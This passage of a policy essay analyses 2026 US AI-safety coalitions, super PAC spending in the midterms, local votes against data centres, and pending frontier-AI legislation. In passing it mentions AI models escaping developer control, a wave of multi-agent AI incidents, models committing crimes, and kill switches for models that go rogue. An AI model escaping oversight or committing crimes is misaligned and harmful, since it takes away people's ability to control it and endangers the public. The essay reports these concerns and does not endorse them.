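On 15 September the Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" at a Washington hotel. Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, both attended. According to *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026), the other scheduled speakers included an archbishop, several union leaders and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic over safety fears.

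Democratic congressman Greg Casar won repeated applause for his answer to the dangers of AI: "We ban AI systems that are too powerful for humans to control." He and Sanders were about to propose a law against superintelligence. But Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, thought the House members' speeches showed how divided Congress was, and she was unsure how the event would lead to concrete action.

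The speakers didn't all mean the same thing by safety. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, told Curi that officials should give safety as much weight as innovation. Her example of a solution was an agreement with Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training. That agreement may be good for students, but it wouldn't help stop a model from escaping its developer's control.

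Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, was also due to speak. She told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in return for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act, because "we don't trade lives". Marsha Blackburn's short-lived deal with Cruz in 2025 was a similar trade. If many parents agree with Garcia, it will be harder to win their support for pre-emption by offering protections for children, which would help state laws on catastrophic risk survive.

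The day after the assembly, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders with a shorter and more specific list of demands. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they asked Congress to let the government set binding safety standards for advanced AI. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and a federal law that would leave states free to go further.

The signatories wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". That statement is typical of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but more surprising from Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Common Sense Media, which advises parents about children's media. About a dozen of the 20 organisations work mainly on something other than advanced AI.

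This is better evidence for the instrumental reply than any of the message tests, because groups concerned with present-day harms endorsed rules aimed at preventing catastrophe. The Institute for Family Studies and Public Citizen had supported the declaration six months earlier, so their concerns may have moved from children and consumers to extinction, as advocates of broad alliances would hope. But the letter also cites that summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents", and AI models that commit crimes might have alarmed these groups without a coalition.

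Everybody left something out to keep the list short. The letter mentions children's chatbots and whistleblowers only as further subjects that deserve attention. It doesn't include a call to ban superintelligence, although the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed it. No unions or churches signed it, and it doesn't mention jobs. The American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, which both opposed the 2025 ban, didn't sign it either. They may have declined, or nobody may have asked them.

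### Should AI safety become a movement?

Transformer's essay *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026) argues that the movement can't achieve its goals without a much broader base. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told Transformer that persuasive arguments will never match the industry's money unless AI safety allies itself with groups that have their own power. He would start with the people AI has already hurt, because they will fight the hardest. They include graduates who can't find work and women humiliated by deepfakes, and Transformer notes that AI safety has few such people.

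Critics fear that a broad movement would drop its demands about extinction risk. Transformer answers that extinction already came last among the public's worries about AI in the Seismic Foundation's survey, so the issue may need support from other causes to get onto the agenda at all. The essay also presents loss of control as an extension of a fear people already have. Someone who resents a few billionaires for deciding the future of her job could easily come to worry about machines that nobody can overrule.

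The essay's argument about violence is weaker. In April somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about extinction. Transformer suggests that a political movement would give frightened people a better outlet, and points out that climate activism hasn't led to the violence one might expect. But the suspect had reportedly already found a movement, having posted 34 messages in the public chat of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development and condemned the attack.

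Leicht had made the case against a movement in 2025, shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. He thinks people who join because they dislike technology companies, or worry about jobs or the environment, would outnumber those who worry about extinction and eventually set the agenda. The movement's demands would also go out of date. If AI safety had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, he argues, its central demand would already be unworkable, but supporters would see any change as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so it is harder to show supporters that a new demand serves the old purpose.

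He also worries that a movement would look manufactured. Senators took the opposition to the 2025 ban seriously because they thought it was genuine. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year organising the populist right, supporters of the ban could have dismissed the phone calls by tracing them to those donors. Senators care less about 5,000 votes from committed activists than about the many other voters who might feel the same way, and paid organising makes the activists a worse guide to what those voters think.

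Finally, outsiders may judge every AI safety group by its angriest members. Transformer's essay gives the example of John Sherman, a former television producer whom the Center for AI Safety hired to lead its public engagement. The center parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language.

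Leicht prefers narrow groups that each speak for people with a particular interest, such as artists, workers or the young. The September letter looks more like his proposal than like a mass movement. Its signatories kept their separate identities, and extinction remained the main subject. They also avoided the problem of outdated demands by asking Congress to empower the government to set standards, which officials could revise as the technology changed. Congress would have to vote again to change an outdated computing threshold written into law.

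His warning about manufactured support fits 2026 better. The Future of Life Institute paid for advertisements and organised both the declaration and the assembly. A sceptical senator could reasonably ask how much of the "pro-human" movement would exist without the institute. Still, surveys by groups with very different aims found that the public did distrust AI companies.

Some people in AI safety object to talking about present harms for another reason. They think the main obstacle is that few people understand what AI companies are trying to build. Audiences hear "superintelligence" and picture a better chatbot, when the companies mean something that could outthink everyone and do its own scientific research. Explaining this takes time, and discussing deepfakes doesn't help unless it leads back to the problem of control. A larger coalition wouldn't help much either if the rules that would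 work are drastic, such as strict limits on who can own AI chips or a pause agreed with China, because politicians will accept such rules only if they understand the danger.

Allies may also unite behind a vague phrase and discover too late that they disagree about what it means. "Human control" could mean that a teacher can override grading software, or that a government can shut down a superintelligence. If Congress passed a law that guaranteed only the teacher's power, many supporters would think they had won.

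This objection is stronger against the declaration than against the letter. People can support an independent audit without understanding superintelligence, and an auditor who does understand it can then look for the right things. But a pause agreed with China would require voters to make large sacrifices for years to prevent something they have never seen, and a coalition united by anger at chatbots might not last.

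Some of the people best known for talking only about extinction have started to look for allies beyond experts, without softening their message. In February, Soares and Yudkowsky met Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley, and in March Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco.

### Where the election money went

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates, had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. A different tracker put the total at $79 million. By Gage's count, groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million and groups that wanted lighter ones spent $27.9 million, so the AI industry's best-known lobby did not have a financial advantage.

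Leading the Future, the industry side's main network, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It launched with about $100 million but was struggling by October. It reported no new donations for the previous quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after OpenAI staff protested (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

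Public First, its main rival, wants binding rules for the most advanced AI and supports candidates from both parties. Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm. At the September assembly, Sanders had told the heads of AI companies to "stop pouring hundreds of millions of dollars into super PACs". If Anthropic had done so, AI safety would have lost its largest source of election money. The network also depends on one of the companies it wants to regulate, which makes it easier for the critics Leicht describes to call its support manufactured.

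Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two smaller groups that Gage calls "AI populists", mostly tried to punish politicians close to the industry. Their money came from technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. In October, a related group warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

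The table shows how the candidates Gage names did in November.

| Candidates | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Backed by Public First | All four won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two safety bills | Four lost and one won |
| Backed by Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz won in Florida | All three in competitive races lost |
| Opposed by Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together | One lost | Nine lost |

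Gage credits the populist groups with a record of "11 for 11". This record counts Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so the groups beat ten people.

Party affiliation explains these results much better than AI does. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House, and Republicans in close races tended to lose whether their money came from AI safety groups or the AI industry. In Florida, Moskowitz beat a Republican whom Public First had supported. Susan Collins of Maine, who had co-sponsored the 2025 amendment to remove the federal ban, lost her Senate seat despite $810,000 in support from a pro-AI group.

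The cryptocurrency industry's super PACs are a useful comparison because they had little to do with AI. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the largest, Fairshake, lost three of its four competitive general-election races. If anger about AI had been the main reason for Leading the Future's losses, we wouldn't expect a crypto group to do about as badly.

To find an effect of AI, we need races where the Democratic wave made little difference. One was the June primary for New York's 12th District, in which every candidate was a Democrat. Public First spent about $15 million to support Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future, the AI industry's network, spent more than $8.1 million against him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future defeated Bores, its most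 prominent target, although Public First outspent it by nearly two to one. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Another was California's 34th District, where the Democrat Jimmy Gomez lost to a challenger from his left, Angela Gonzalez Torres. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that she had repeatedly attacked him for taking help from Leading the Future. A national swing against Republicans can't explain his loss. It is the best sign in the table that AI money could hurt a candidate, though voters may have preferred her for other reasons.

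Pete Ricketts, a senator from Nebraska, was the winning Republican whom Public First supported. Even his win is weak evidence that AI safety money helps, because the cryptocurrency industry spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent.

### What voters had in mind

Polls after the election seem to contradict each other about how much AI mattered. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

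The most likely explanation is that the pollsters measured different things. A voter can call AI, prices and corruption all major factors, but will probably choose prices if asked which mattered most. In the NBC poll, 23% called AI and data centres crucial. That is a large share, but a technology lobbyist pointed out that it was the lowest figure for any of the poll's five issues. Merchant, a critic of the industry, replied that voters see inequality, data centres and billionaires' election spending as connected. If he is right, an exit poll that treats them as separate issues will understate AI's effect on the vote.

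AI could still have helped Democrats at the margin. Climate Power, a campaign group, commissioned an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026), though the group had an interest in the result. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

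None of this shows that voters were thinking about extinction. A person who told NBC that "AI and data centers" were crucial might have been worried about superintelligence or about electricity bills. Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns, said the voters he heard from felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI had done. Advocates of almost any AI rule can appeal to that feeling, but it doesn't favour rules against catastrophe over other kinds.

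### The vote against data centres

Voters made their clearest decision about AI in local ballots. In 41 contests over data centres across ten states, opponents of development won 40. Nearly 20 of these were in Ohio, and the industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota. Because these votes were directly about data centres, they are better evidence of voters' views on AI than the races for Congress. Opponents included many Trump supporters as well as people on the left.

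Local opposition may also slow AI more than any safety law has so far. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term bans on new data centres could affect about 45% of the capacity companies planned to add in the United States. People who voted to protect their water supply or keep their bills down might therefore give safety researchers more time, whether or not they meant to.

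That would be a case of concern about present harms affecting survival, but it could easily go wrong. Companies can build in another county or another country. If American developers slow down while foreign rivals don't, their lead shrinks, and in the 2013 race model a smaller lead makes the leader cut precautions. A town council also has no way to lift its ban in exchange for a safety test, and refusing a new building doesn't let it decide what the company trains in the buildings it already has.

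Leicht's fear of capture looks most plausible here. Data centres give people a nearby target and a vote they can win, which federal audits don't. A movement that followed its supporters' enthusiasm might put nearly all its effort into stopping construction. But the September letter didn't mention data centres, so the groups that wrote it had avoided this so far.

### The Republicans who lost

Public First had backed Republicans because it believed both parties must take responsibility for AI safety. Most of its Republican candidates lost with the rest of their party. Supporting AI safety didn't necessarily lose them votes, but Public First's money wasn't enough for them to win. Other Republicans may conclude that they have little to gain from supporting AI safety.

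This matters because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 seats, so they would need four Republican votes. President Trump would also have to sign the bill, unless Congress had enough votes to override his veto.

The populist groups made the alliance look more partisan. Nine of the ten politicians they helped defeat were Republicans, and Gage says they want Democrats to become the party that stands up to AI money. This may help win the next election, but it makes Public First's job harder. It also fits the prediction by one of Ngo's reviewers that elections would polarise AI safety.

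Not all Republicans have moved away from it, though. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Brett Guthrie, who chairs a powerful House committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue". Even Leading the Future spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Perhaps it just wanted to back a likely winner, but it evidently didn't think his bill disqualified him.

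### Where AI ethics stood

Some people and organisations close to AI ethics joined these alliances, but the field as a whole did not. Whittaker endorsed the declaration, and Public Citizen supported both it and the September letter. The Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute did not sign the letter. Gage treats AI ethics as a separate faction that has influence but spent no money on the elections.

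Older complaints about AI safety haven't gone away. Transformer's essay quotes the Brookings Institution, a think tank, which wrote in 2025 that the dominant discussion of AI safety often puts "abstract future scenarios" ahead of harms to marginalised communities. The alliances of 2026 partly answered this complaint by talking about children and workers, but they did much less for someone who can't get a loan because of a biased model.

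Part of the wider left was openly hostile. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published on the day of the assembly, blamed Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone for "mass panic". They thought existing laws could deal with AI. Amodei had just proposed that the biggest developers coordinate to slow down, and Wimbish and Dayen suspected this was a cartel, convenient for companies that were spending far more than they could easily afford.

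Wimbish and Dayen's suspicion is reasonable, because rivals that are allowed to agree on how fast to develop a product could also agree on what to charge for it. But this is an argument against letting companies write the rules, which the signatories of the September letter also opposed. They wanted the government to set standards because AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules". They disagree with Wimbish and Dayen mainly about whether the danger calls for new laws. The White House was reportedly able to act against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under existing law, but only after their release, and the signatories want independent checks before release.

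### What has become law

By early December, Congress had not passed any of the safety rules these alliances wanted, including Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence and the FRONTIER Act. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were reportedly working on another bill, but a deal was still far off in October. The White House had set up a Super Intelligence Force, which ordered a report on AI risks and began work on a system for reporting incidents. The report doesn't require companies to do anything, though this work could lead to binding rules.

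The existing binding rules on catastrophic risk came from the states. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act predate the declaration. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, after the declaration but before the assembly and the letter, and there is no good evidence that the new alliances were responsible for it. The alliances can take some credit for maintaining pressure against pre-emption, which would have weakened all three laws.

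New rules may follow in 2027. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act within a few months, with compulsory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it, because the defeat could turn him against the advisers who steered him away from regulation. Both predictions depend on politicians interpreting the election as a demand for AI safety, even though most voters were concerned with other issues.

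Democrats also have to agree among themselves. They won with many kinds of candidate and little consensus on AI. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect that pressure to deliver results will divide the party. They think voters in 2028 will judge it by whether its AI policies have changed their daily lives. Voters could notice lower electricity bills or safer chatbots, but they wouldn't notice that a law had prevented a catastrophe.

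In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), published on 1 December, Lori Trahan argues that voters backed guardrails and that Democrats must deliver them before 2028. She is still revising her bill, the FRONTIER Act, which began as an attempt to override the states that already had rules against catastrophe. It will be an early test of whether the Democrats' guardrails include such rules.
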